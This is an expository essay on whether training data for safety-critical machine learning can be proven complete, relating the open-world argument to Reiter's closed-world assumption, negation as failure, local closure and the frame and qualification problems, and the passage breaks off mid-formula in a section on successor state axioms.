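# The Closed-World Assumption, the Qualification Problem and the Claim That Training Data Cannot Be Proven Complete

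## The claim that training data cannot be proven complete

An engineer building a pedestrian detector for a car trains a program on many camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Before the car goes on sale, the engineer has to show an assessor that these images cover the conditions in which customers will drive, including rain, low sun, small children and someone half hidden behind a van. Safety engineers make the open-world argument that no one can prove a training set covers everything the car will meet, because the road is an open world, where things turn up that nobody thought of.

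Even a very simple case requires a long list of what the data must cover. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents their full safety argument for its pedestrian detector. They made the conditions as easy as they could: a rural single-lane road with clear markings, daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at a constant speed. They still required images of every type of pedestrian, every angle from which the camera can see an upright person, and every distance from 10 to 100 metres to someone crossing. They ran eight of the simulator's human figures through 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in total. The scenarios for a figure crossing from the left, for example, combined 4 speeds, 7 angles and 10 starting distances.

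They published a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The method they followed requires 34 items of evidence. Safety cases are also written for systems other than cars. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) drew up reusable arguments of this type for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*.

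The "stated use" comes from the *operational design domain*, the declared conditions under which the makers intend an automated system to work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standard automotive definition, which includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A lorry meant for motorways in daylight has a different domain from a taxi meant for a city centre at night.

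*Training data completeness* means that the data contain every condition in the domain that matters for safe behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, includes completeness among the properties a safe dataset needs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains it as coverage of the defined input space, of safety-critical scenarios and of plausible disturbances of the data. Its example of a failure is a dataset without night images for a car that will drive at night. *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, similarly refers to "sufficient coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined operating environment". Both sources measure coverage against a definition of what the system will encounter. An engineer can find the missing night images because the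 definition already includes night, but this check does not show whether the definition itself includes everything that matters on the road.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the open-world argument runs as follows.

1. Whether the system behaves safely depends on the conditions in which it works.
2. The training data must therefore cover every condition that is relevant to safe behaviour.
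3. To prove that the data cover every relevant condition, one needs a complete list of the relevant conditions.
4. No list of relevant conditions can be shown to be complete.
5. Therefore no one can prove that the training data cover every relevant condition.

The conclusion is only about what can be proven. A training set might contain everything relevant, by luck or by hard work, but if premise 4 is true, no one could demonstrate that it does.

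Premises 1 and 2 explain why anyone would want proof that training data is complete. *The Safety of Autonomy* uses the example of a drive from York to London. A human driver fills in the unstated details along the way, whereas an autonomous system has to make those decisions itself. Its design or its data must therefore supply what an instructor could leave unsaid to a human driver.

One objection to premise 3 is that engineers could sample the world instead of listing everything in it. Sampling gives good evidence, but not the proof that premise 3 is about. A pollster does not list every possible opinion before sampling voters, and an engineer could likewise record on real roads and capture details that nobody listed. Abrecht and colleagues recommend something close to this, using the declared domain to plan where and when to record and relying on real-world recording to pick up unspecified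 details. But a random sample only supports an estimate, and the estimate is poorest for rare events with severe consequences, which are the ones a safety engineer most needs to know about. The estimate also assumes that the world stays as it was during the recording.

### Three readings of premise 4

Most of the weight rests on premise 4, and "cannot be shown to be complete" can mean at least three different things.

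On the *length reading*, the list has an end but is too long for anyone to write out or to fill with data. Aviation offers a worked case. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that their test data cover the whole operational design domain, and EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* treats the completeness and representativeness of data as a research task of its own. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned the demand into a count for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. Cut into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 values, they give

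100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Leaving out the previous advice and keeping the other aircraft in level flight reduced this to 192,000. Removing encounters that cannot end in a conflict left 76,416. The 1.97 million rows of existing data fell into 2,001 of these, or 2.62 per cent.

The low figure is understandable, since nobody generated those data with coverage in mind. The program prints the missing combinations, and engineers can simulate them until none is left. So where length is the only obstacle, premise 4 is a matter of effort. But the count considers only five variables. An encounter that differs in some sixth respect, such as a third aircraft nearby, falls into a box that may already count as covered. The largest cut, 99.7 per cent, came from a decision about which variables to set aside, and counting inside the remaining boxes cannot check that decision.

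On the *endlessness reading*, there is always another condition to add to the list. Abrecht and colleagues lean toward this reading when they call the variability of driving practically infinite and point out that a description down to the level of pixels becomes impossible. The qualifier "practically" is needed because a camera with a fixed number of pixels and brightness levels can deliver only finitely many different images, so at that level the list is extremely long but not endless. Change in the world is a better argument for endlessness, since nobody knows what people will be riding in ten years. Their example is the electric scooter, which many detection datasets lack because nobody foresaw it, and whose rider a detector would generally label a pedestrian.

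It can still be possible to prove something about every item on an endless list. Mathematicians do this for the whole numbers, because a simple rule generates them all. Borg and colleagues use seven angles to represent the infinitely many between 30 and 150 degrees, which is reasonable if the detector's behaviour changes smoothly from one angle to the next. An endless list prevents a proof when no known rule generates the further items, and there seems to be no such rule for items like scooters.

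On the *closure reading*, nothing inside the list can show that it is finished. This can happen with a list of three items. Someone who finds a slip of paper with the names of three dinner guests cannot tell from the slip whether the host invited a fourth. It takes the host's word, or a line at the bottom reading "and nobody else", and that line could be false. Any statement that a given list contains everything of its kind is a *closure statement*, whether people assume it, decree it or argue for it. (Database designers have a wholesale version, the closed-world assumption, by which whatever cannot be proved from the stored facts counts as false.)

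Borg and colleagues had a closure statement available because they took the simulator's catalogue of human figures as the population of their world, rather than observing traffic or studying accident statistics. The statement is correct in the simulator, since no figure from outside the catalogue can step into the road. The catalogue's eight entries include no girls and no female road workers, which Borg and colleagues point out as a limit. If the same eight entries were used for a real road, the list would look just as complete, but the closure statement would be false.

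Abrecht and colleagues come close to stating premise 4 when they call it "practically impossible to determine the set of all relevant properties" of the world. Their reasons draw on all three readings: multiplying combinations, a changing world and unspecified unknowns. Combining them is reasonable for engineers, who face all three problems together. But it makes the argument harder to judge, because an answer to one reading may not address another, as when faster computers help with length but not with closure.

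### From the open world to the data

In *What's Really Different with AI?* (July 2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several industrial firms tried to separate the difficulties that come from machine learning from those that come from the road. They start from Burton and Herd's three sources of uncertainty: the environment is complex and partly unknown, observations suffer from noise and limited fields of view, and the system has to decide with incomplete information. For learned components, the matching sources are the input space and task, the data, and the trained model. Anything the developers do not know about the environment can thus leave a gap in their definition of the input space, and then in the training data.

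They trace one such gap through a hypothetical case. An automated car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Analysis shows that the car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of people it cannot see, and that the specification omitted hidden areas where people might be standing. At this stage the fault does not depend on how the car is built. But if perception and decision-making are learned, it leads to a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas.

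The case illustrates how a condition gets onto the list. Somebody thought of the scenario, and the requirement followed. There is no way to tell from the analysis how many comparable scenarios nobody has thought of.

Nolte and colleagues claim that developers can reduce the remaining risk but cannot remove it, because the uncertainty that comes from the open world "can never be eliminated". They do not claim that completeness is unprovable. They ask manufacturers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, keep monitoring the cars in service, and ground the fleet if necessary. They also insist that a car with hand-written rules would face the same uncertainty, so premises 1 and 4 are not about machine learning. Learning adds the demand, in premise 2, that the *data* provide the coverage.

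### Four terms from logic

A *predicate* is an expression that is true or false of things. For example, "is shut on Sundays" is true of some shops and false of others. The predicates or attributes people use to describe conditions make up a vocabulary, and a list can contain only what its vocabulary can express. The vocabulary of the simulator's crossing scenarios includes speed, angle and starting distance, but not the pedestrian's umbrella.

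Premises *entail* a conclusion when it is impossible for all of them to be true and the conclusion false. If every shop in the street is shut on Sundays, and the bakery is a shop in the street, then the bakery is shut on Sundays. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses entailment in an argument about a pedestrian detector. Its premises are that, throughout the training data, the detector's box covers the human-drawn label when enlarged to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height, and that the label always contains the pedestrian. These premises entail that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian throughout the training data. To extend this conclusion to the road, the proof needs one more premise, that the training data faithfully approximate the operational design domain. The proof is valid, but the open-world argument challenges this last premise.

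Reasoning is *monotonic* when adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose a passer-by sees the bakery selling bread one Sunday. The two original premises still entail that the bakery is shut on Sundays, even with this new premise added. Rejecting that conclusion requires giving up one of the original premises.

A *defeasible* conclusion is reasonable now but may have to be withdrawn when a new fact arrives. If a bakery's door is locked at noon and the lights are off, a customer can reasonably conclude that it has probably closed for the day. If the customer then notices a card in the window saying "back in ten minutes", that conclusion is no longer reasonable, even though the door is still locked and the lights are still off. The monitoring that Nolte and colleagues ask for treats the judgement that a car is safe enough as defeasible, since a report from the road can overturn it.

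Between 1969 and 1980, logicians tried to write down what a database leaves out, what an action leaves unchanged, and what an action needs in order to succeed. The last of these is the qualification problem, in which the list of preconditions is hard to complete, much as the list in premise 4 is. The logicians' examples are small enough to check line by line, so we can see which of the three readings applies to each, and then ask whether what holds for an action's preconditions also holds for training data.

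## A flight timetable: when a missing record counts as a no

A passenger looks up Air Canada flight 103, finds no entry taking it from Vancouver to Toulouse, and concludes that it does not fly that route. Airlines list only the flights they run and leave readers to infer that there are no others. Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used this example to introduce the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever cannot be proved from the stored facts is false. He wrote it as a technical report at the University of British Columbia and published it in 1978. Under the alternative, the open-world assumption, whatever is neither proved nor disproved stays unknown, so the passenger could not conclude whether the flight goes to Toulouse.

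### Who does not teach B?

Reiter's main example is a record of who teaches whom. There are four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C).

| Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | recorded | recorded | |
| b | | recorded | |
| c | | | recorded |
| d | | | |

Four of the twelve possible pairs are on record: a–A, a–B, b–B and c–C. The eight missing pairs are a–C, b–A, b–C, c–A, c–B, d–A, d–B and d–C.

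The open-world answer to the question "Who does not teach B?" is the empty set. The four recorded pairs show that a and b teach B, and they do not rule out that c and d do too. The empty set does not mean that everyone teaches B, only that the record does not prove that any particular teacher does not. Most people would instead look down the middle column and answer c and d.

Under the closed-world assumption, each of the eight blanks counts as a no, so "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B" become premises, and the answer is {c, d}.

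The school could get the same answer without assuming anything if it also recorded the eight negative facts. Reiter's objection was that negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. An airline with 500 flights and 100 cities has 500 × 100 × 99 = 4,950,000 possible statements that a particular flight goes from one city to another. If each flight has one origin and one destination, 500 of them are true, and closure lets the airline store only those. Reiter replaced the long list of negative facts with a short closure statement, but that statement has to be justified.

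### The added negations

Closure works by adding premises to the database. Let DB be the stored facts and rules, P any predicate in the database, and t any named object or sequence of named objects. The set of added negations is

N = { ¬P(t) : DB ⊬ P(t) },

where ¬ means "not" and ⊬ means "does not prove". For a query Q, a *closed-world answer* is any t of the right type for which

DB ∪ N ⊢ Q(t).

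A tuple t is a closed-world answer if Q(t) can be proved from the database DB together with the added negations N. For an open-world answer, Q(t) must be provable from DB alone. In the teaching example, N has eight members and Q(x) is "x does not teach B".

The definition uses what cannot be proved rather than what is not stored because a database can contain rules as well as rows. In one of Reiter's examples, an inventory includes the rule that the firm Foobar supplies all widgets. No row pairs Foobar with the widget w1, but the rule implies that Foobar supplies it, so N does not contain the statement that Foobar doesn't supply w1.

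Reiter also proved that a program doesn't need to compute N, which could be enormous. If DB and N are consistent, the program can answer a simple question containing "not" by answering the positive question and removing those answers from the full set. For example, to find the teachers who do not teach B, it finds those who provably do, a and b, and removes them from {a, b, c, d}, leaving {c, d}.

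This type of reasoning is not monotonic, because a new record can overturn any no that rests on closure. For example, if a clerk adds a row pairing d with B, then "d does not teach B" drops out of N and the answer shrinks to {c}.

### When closure leads to a contradiction

Suppose the clerk hears that one of the two remaining teachers has taken on student B, but not which one, and records "c teaches B or d teaches B". Neither half can be proved, so closure adds both "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B". Together these contradict the clerk's record. Reiter's own example, a database containing only "Pa or Pb", has the same form.

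He showed that this never happens with a consistent *Horn* database, in which every statement is a Horn clause. A *clause* consists of simple parts joined by "or", each of which affirms or denies something. A Horn clause has at most one part that affirms. "Flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver" is a Horn clause with a single part. The rule that all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals is also a Horn clause, because it means "this flight does not go from Boston to Los Angeles, or it serves meals". The clerk's new entry is not a Horn clause because it affirms two things.

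A consistent Horn database stays consistent when everything provable is taken as true and everything else as false. A rule with a single conclusion still holds, because whenever its conditions are provable, its conclusion is too. A clause made only of denials could fail only if everything it denies in combination were provable, and then the database would already have been inconsistent. With "c or d teaches B", by contrast, the whole statement is provable but neither half is, so taking both halves as false contradicts it.

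Every Horn database is safe, but so are some others, and Reiter wrote that he knew of no exact test for which ones are. If the clerk learns that the new teacher is d and adds that fact, the "or" statement can stay in the database without harm, because closure now rules out only c as the teacher of B.

Jack Minker proposed a repair in 1982, the generalized closed-world assumption, which Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, explain in terms of minimal models. A *model* is a way the facts could be that makes everything in the database true, and it is *minimal* if no fact can be taken out of it without making something in the database false. With the clerk's "or" on record, there are two minimal models, one in which c teaches B and one in which d does. Minker's rule denies a simple fact only if it is false in every minimal model. It still denies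 that b teaches A, but leaves open whether c teaches B. (Circumscription, John McCarthy's rule for reasoning about preconditions, also relies on minimal models.)

A consistent database can still give false answers. Reiter's original table is Horn, so closing it can never produce a contradiction. But if d does teach B and the clerk forgot to enter it, closure yields the false statement that d does not teach B, and nothing in the database conflicts with that statement. The table has only twelve cells, so neither length nor endlessness is the obstacle, and the example illustrates the closure reading alone.

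### Negation as failure

A program that applies Reiter's rule has to establish that no proof exists. In 1978, the year Reiter's paper appeared in print, Clark's *Negation as Failure* described a rule that a program can follow directly, which is to infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails.

The two rules differ when a search never ends. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a textbook section on the closed-world assumption, describes a database with the single rule "p if p". To prove p, the program must first prove p, and so on for ever. Reiter's definition makes p false because no proof of it exists, but Clark's rule gives no answer because the search never fails.

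Clark justified his rule with what he called the *completed database*, in which "if" becomes "if and only if". The textbook's example is the wiring of a house. Under one rule, a wire is live if a second wire is live and a switch is up. Under another, it is live if a third wire is live and the switch is down. The completed version adds that the wire is live in no other circumstances. Clark showed that whatever his rule denies is also false according to the completed database. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, so for these programs the rule yields exactly the denials that the completed database entails.

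The words "in no other circumstances" are a closure statement about the ways a wire can get power. If an electrician has run a temporary cable to the wire, that statement is false, and the program will report that the wire is dead when it is live.

### What entitles a database to closure

Reiter wrote that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school did not know whether a teaches C, it could not treat the blank in that cell as a no. He added that the assumption is fortunately warranted in most applications, but did not explain why.

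One explanation, which goes beyond Reiter's paper, is that the people who keep such databases often have authority over the facts. An airline's planners create flights by scheduling them, whereas a birdwatcher has to find out which birds live in a wood. A clerk may still leave a flight out of the database, but the airline can correct the mistake by checking what it decided to schedule. This authority covers only the schedule. Whether the plane takes off today also depends on fog and strikes, about which no timetable has complete information.

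*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes closure as reasonable in cases such as a company's database of its employees and orders, student records where becoming a student requires a formal sign-up, and membership of the major sports leagues. These cases fit the explanation above well, because in each one an organisation creates the fact by registering it. For example, someone who attends every lecture but never signs up is not a student.

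An even safer case comes from *CLARE*, a report on a system that answers English questions from a database. It distinguishes "x and y stand in this relationship" from "the database records that x and y stand in this relationship". The second statement is closed by construction, since looking in the database settles it. Inferring one from the other requires a further premise about how the records relate to the world, because the first statement is generally not closed.

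A highway authority decides the speed limits and official signs on a road, so it could vouch for a complete list of them, but nobody decides whether a mattress will fall off a lorry or a child will run after a ball. A list of such events contains what people have seen or imagined, so an event may be missing only because nobody has thought of it yet. In Borg and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the makers decide which pedestrians can appear, just as an airline decides which flights it runs.

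### A missing row and a missing column

Closure is of limited use even to a school with full authority over its timetable. The teaching table has one column for the teacher and one for the student. It has no row for c and B, so closure lets us conclude that c does not teach B. But the head cannot use closure to find out who teaches B on Fridays, because the table has no column for the day. Every statement in N uses only a predicate and objects already in the database, so closure cannot reveal that a column is missing.

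The same is true of missing objects. Reiter starts from a fixed list of four teachers, and the program subtracts from that list. If the school has a fifth teacher, e, who does not teach B either, the answer should include e, but the program still returns {c, d}. Anyone who takes {c, d} as the full answer therefore assumes that no rows are missing, that the list of teachers is complete, and that the existing columns are enough for the purpose.

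What a missing record means also depends on which predicate the database uses. Suchenek and Sunderraman describe a firm with five pending orders, of which order 2 is late. If the firm records late orders under DELAY, the absence of order 3 implies that it is on time, but if the firm records punctual orders under ON-TIME, the same absence implies that it is late. The firm would record whichever kind is rarer, to save space. When only order 1 is on time, the single entry ON-TIME(1) replaces four entries under DELAY. If a clerk forgets to enter order 3, the database will therefore treat it as on time or late depending on which predicate the firm chose to save space.

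Razniewski and colleagues build this limit into their definition of completeness. They compare a database with an ideal one that contains every true statement expressible with a given set of predicates. A database is complete for a query if it gives the same result as the ideal one. Someone must fix the predicates before making the comparison, and some predicates are too vague to fix. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but in their survey they ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should also count. If nobody can say, there is no ideal list of Einstein's hobbies to compare with a real one.

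In the VerticalCAS count, likewise, the uncovered combinations were missing rows, and the third aircraft nearby was a missing column.

### Closing part of a database

Most databases are complete about some things but not others. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management*, a 2014 doctoral thesis, credits Motro with the first statements that a database is complete for only certain queries, and Halevy with similar statements about parts of a table.

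Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, developed this idea with the example of a computer science department's phone list. The list is complete for members of the department but not for outside collaborators. They write this as

LCWA(Telephone(p, t), Department(p, CS)),

where LCWA stands for "local closed-world assumption". It means that for every person p in the computer science department, the table contains every phone number t that p has. The second part of the formula is a *window of expertise*, which marks off where the list is complete. Bart Delvaux belongs to the department, and the list gives one number for him, so the answer to whether he has some other number is no. Lien Desmet belongs to the philosophy department, so the same question about her gets the answer "unknown". David Finner, a biologist,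 has no number on the list at all, and whether he has a phone is also unknown.

Their other example includes a reason for believing the declaration. Each county keeps a database of its car owners for tax purposes. When an owner moves, the old county sends the record to the new one, so the Bronx database is complete for owners who live in the Bronx. It also contains some owners from Queens, but is not complete for Queens. The Bronx tax office lacks the airline's authority over the facts, because it does not decide who owns a car. Its declaration is only as reliable as the transfer procedure, which is meant to catch every case. If a record were lost between two counties, its owner would be missing from a table that everyone took to be complete.

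Partial closure requires a decision about each part of a database, and people do not always agree. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) describes one such controversy over web data. OWL, a standard language for describing such data, treats missing facts as unknown, while SHACL, a newer language for checking data, seems to need closure. Both choices make sense for their purposes. A program that checks whether every customer record has an address must treat a missing address as an error, even though the customer presumably has one.

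### How people justify completeness declarations today

Large public databases such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, have no authority over most of what they record. Razniewski and colleagues survey how people still argue that parts of these databases are complete.

The simplest way to know that a list is complete is for someone to say so. Wikipedia and the film database IMDb both carry such notes, for example that a cast list is complete. An outside count can also serve as a check. If a reliable source gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the database contains 218, any further candidate is an error. This works well for prizes because the committee that awards them knows how many it has awarded.

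Other arguments rely on how well known a fact would be. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) points out that someone not known to be the president of any country is most likely not one, since a president would almost certainly be recorded. It also describes a more cautious rule, which assumes that if a database lists at least one item of some kind for a person, it lists them all. The survey reports that this rule is often right, but the rule fails on the survey's own sample entry for Marie Curie. The entry lists her Nobel Prize in Physics and a Franklin Medal, so the rule would wrongly imply that she never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Programs that combined several such clues did well on nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, where it was still hard to predict whether the database was missing any of a person's spouses.

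There are also statistical methods, which come from counting animals. A biologist catches 7 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. If 40 per cent of the next day's catch have marks, the pond probably holds about 7 / 0.4 = 17.5 fish. For databases that volunteers edit, one version of this idea estimates the true size of a class as

D / (1 − f₁/n),

where D is the number of members already in the database, n is the number that came up in a sample of recent edits, and f₁ is the number that came up exactly once. With 100 members on record, 50 in the sample and 10 of those seen only once, the estimate is 100 / 0.8 = 125, so about 25 are missing. If none had been seen only once, the estimate would be that nothing is missing. On Wikidata, estimates of this type converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested.

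The formula does not identify the missing 25. It also assumes that each edit is a random draw from the real world, although volunteers presumably write more about famous paintings than obscure ones. And it requires a class with clear boundaries, such as the countries recognised by the United Nations. Razniewski and colleagues restrict themselves to such classes, and note that the true total is known for few of them, which makes the methods hard to test. Road hazards are harder still, because there is no agreed definition of a single hazard and no true total to check against.

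Recent work on language models takes the completeness declaration as given. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether six models follow a stated rule about missing facts. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and been approved. The record shows that it passed but does not mention approval. The statement that it may go live is unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption. Under partial closure, the answer depends on which predicates the prompt declares complete.

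The models did worst under partial closure. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6 per cent of all the questions correctly, but where the rule affected the answer, it was right under all three rules in only 77.4 per cent of scenarios. Under partial closure, it often answered "unknown" when the prompt had declared the relevant predicate complete, but it never treated an unknown fact as false. Llama 4 Maverick was right under all three rules in 99.3 per cent of these scenarios, so the questions were probably clear enough. The test stipulated that the declaration was true, so the models only had to apply it. In a real company, somebody would first have to find out whether every approval is recorded.

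## A telephone call: stating what an action leaves unchanged

A timetable describes how things stand. A planning program must also work out how things will stand after it acts, and most of what it needs to know is that nothing else has changed. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. In one of their examples, person p looks up person q's number in the telephone book and then dials it. The plan is plainly good, but their premises did not entail that p would end up talking to q.

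### The telephone that might have vanished

Their notation has three main parts. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the premises state only a few facts about it. A *fluent* is anything whose value depends on the situation. For example, has(p, Telephone, s) is true if p has the telephone in situation s. result(p, a, s) is the situation after p carries out action a in situation s. Logicians call this way of describing change the *situation calculus*.

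Let s₀ be the situation at the start. The premises come down to the following.

- In s₀, p has a telephone and a telephone book that lists q, and q is at home.
- If p has a book that lists q, then p knows q's number after looking it up.
- If q is at home and p has a telephone, then p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number.

Looking up the number leads to a new situation,

s₁ = result(p, lookup(q, Phone-book), s₀).

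In s₁, p knows the number. The rule about dialling also requires that, in s₁, q is at home and p has the telephone. The premises assert both facts only for s₀. If telephones vanished whenever someone opened a directory, all the premises could be true and the call would still fail, so the premises do not entail the conversation.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the rule about looking up a number. The new version also stated that q stays in the same place and that p keeps whatever p had. This worked, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc", and other actions would need similar ones. Logicians call such a statement of non-change a *frame axiom*. With n actions and m fluents, McCarthy and Hayes pointed out, one might have to write mn of them. For 20 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to

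20 × 100 = 2,000 statements.

The true number is a little lower, since every useful action changes something. If each action changes three fluents, 60 of the 2,000 pairs are effects and 1,940 are non-effects. Statements of non-effects are dull. For example, Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their lecture slides, *Actions*, that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada.

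In logic, the *frame problem* is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. Philosophers later used the name for a wider problem about relevance. The word "frame" comes from one of McCarthy and Hayes's suggestions, which they borrowed from programming. An instruction that gives one variable a new value leaves all the others unchanged. A logician could likewise attach fluents to a frame, describe each action by the fluents it changes, and presume that the rest stay the same.

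So far the obstacle is the length of the list. Once someone has chosen the actions and fluents and correctly listed which actions change which fluents, a program can print the remaining pairs.

### Seven ways for the call to fail

The same paper contains a harder difficulty. Even if everything stays put, the call may not go through, and McCarthy and Hayes gave seven possible reasons:

1. Someone has torn out the page with q's number.
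2. p is blind.
3. Someone has deliberately inked out the number.
4. The telephone company printed the wrong number.
5. q has only just got a telephone.
6. The phone system is out of order.
7. Something suddenly incapacitates q.

The first five difficulties make the lookup fail, and the last two make the call fail. A logician can exclude each one by adding a condition to the rules, such as "and the page is intact". But McCarthy and Hayes could think of as many further difficulties as they wished, so they judged it impractical to exclude them one by one.

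The 2,000 frame axioms come from pairing actions with fluents already in the vocabulary, but most of the exceptions introduce new fluents. The original premises do not mention torn pages, blindness or ink, so no program could find these exceptions by combining the terms it had. In database terms, the new fluents are missing columns. Adding them also makes the frame problem bigger, because seven more fluents with 20 actions require up to 140 more statements of non-change, such as that opening a door does not tear a page out of the telephone book.

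McCarthy and Hayes described this second difficulty as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" and considered it important for artificial intelligence. McCarthy later named it the qualification problem.

### Normally, consistent and probably

They hoped to avoid the list of exceptions by adding three operators to the logic. Here Φ stands for any sentence.

- *normally(Φ)* means that Φ is what usually happens. The person who writes the rules supplies it.
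- *consistent(Φ)* means that Φ does not contradict the sentences accepted so far.
- *probably(Φ)* follows from normally(Φ) and consistent(Φ) together.

The rule about dialling then becomes "if q is at home, then normally p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number". If nothing on record contradicts the conversation, the program concludes that it will probably take place. But if the record says that the phone system is "kaput" and that dialling never leads to a conversation when the system is kaput, then the conversation contradicts the record. The program can no longer derive consistent(Φ), so it can't conclude that the conversation will probably take place. This makes the conclusion defeasible without the dialling rule having to mention the phone system.

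Someone still has to supply the connecting rule. If a clerk records that squirrels have chewed through the cable, the program will continue to predict a conversation until it has a rule linking chewed cables to failed calls. It will also predict a conversation if the system has broken down and nobody has recorded the fact, because a missing report of trouble counts as no trouble, much as a missing flight counts as no flight.

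McCarthy and Hayes also saw that no program can always work out whether a sentence is consistent with a set of others, so a real one would have to make do with a limited check. Another problem came from their rule that if several sentences entail Φ, and each of them is probable, then Φ is probable. In a raffle where one of 100 tickets is certain to win, each ticket will probably lose, so the rule wrongly implies that all of them will probably lose. McCarthy and Hayes expected that their systems would sometimes derive "probably" of a contradiction, and proposed that the program should then search for its source. They warned that the ideas were very tentative and "may prove useless, especially in their present form".

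They also suggested that a similar method might deal with the frame problem, and many researchers tried this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the aim as formalising the *common sense law of inertia*, by which we assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. If someone moves a red object into the garden, we assume that it is still red, but we change our minds if we learn that it landed in a pot of blue paint. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a rule because it is monotonic, so researchers developed non-monotonic logics, including circumscription.

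### A gun that unloads itself

One way to make the law of inertia exact is to consider only the models in which as little as possible changes. In the mid-1980s, two computer scientists at Yale found a very simple story in which this gives the wrong result. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that researchers had studied the technical properties of these logics in detail but had mostly not tried them on practical problems. Their own test became known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man who was alive at the start. Hanks and McDermott's longer paper of 1987, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, has four axioms for it:

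1. The man is alive in s₀.
2. The gun is loaded after someone loads it.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the man dead, and counts as *abnormal* with respect to his being alive.
4. A fluent that holds before an action still holds afterwards, unless the action is abnormal with respect to that fluent.

The logic then keeps abnormality to a minimum. Two different stories pass this test.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormal step |
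|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected story | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | dead | shooting ends the man's life |
| Unwanted story | loaded, alive | not loaded, alive | alive | waiting unloads the gun |

In the unwanted story, the gun somehow loses its bullets during the wait. The shot is then harmless, so nothing abnormal happens when the trigger is pulled. Each story needs exactly one abnormal step, so both are minimal models, like the two that arose when the school clerk recorded "c teaches B or d teaches B". A logic that accepts only what holds in every minimal model cannot conclude that the man is dead.

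Most people immediately reject the second story because waiting does not unload guns, but the axioms do not include that fact. It is a frame axiom, one of the many that minimizing change was supposed to make unnecessary. Minimization limits the amount of change regardless of what could have caused it.

In a reply to Hanks and McDermott, *temporal reasoning and default logic* (1986), McCarthy accepted that circumscription, combined with the existing theories of abnormality, did not always give the intended results. He did not yet know whether to change circumscription, the theories or both. Sandewall collected about a dozen such puzzles and found that most of the popular approaches still failed on them, according to a 1991 assessment quoted in Schubert's *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (1994).

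One repair is to prefer models in which changes happen as late as possible. This selects the expected story, since the man's death comes later than the unloading of the gun. But it works badly when people reason backwards. If a driver parks on Monday and finds the car gone on Friday, the rule implies that the car was stolen just before the driver returned.

### Reiter's answer: list what can change each fluent

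Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, returned to ordinary monotonic logic. His method lists everything that can change a given fluent, instead of preferring little change. Brachman and Levesque show the steps with an object that can break.

1. *Write down the known effects.* A fragile object breaks if a robot drops it. Any object breaks if a bomb explodes next to it. A broken object becomes whole if a robot repairs it.
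2. *Group them by fluent.* For "broken", let P be the condition that the action is one of those that make it true: dropping the object when it is fragile, or exploding a bomb next to it. Let N be the condition that the action makes it false, which here means repairing the object.
3. *Assume that both groups are complete.* If the object was whole and is now broken, then P must have been met. If it was broken and is now whole, then N must have been met.
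4. *Combine everything into one statement.* The result is a *successor state axiom*.

For a fluent F, an action a and a situation s, the axiom is

F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)),

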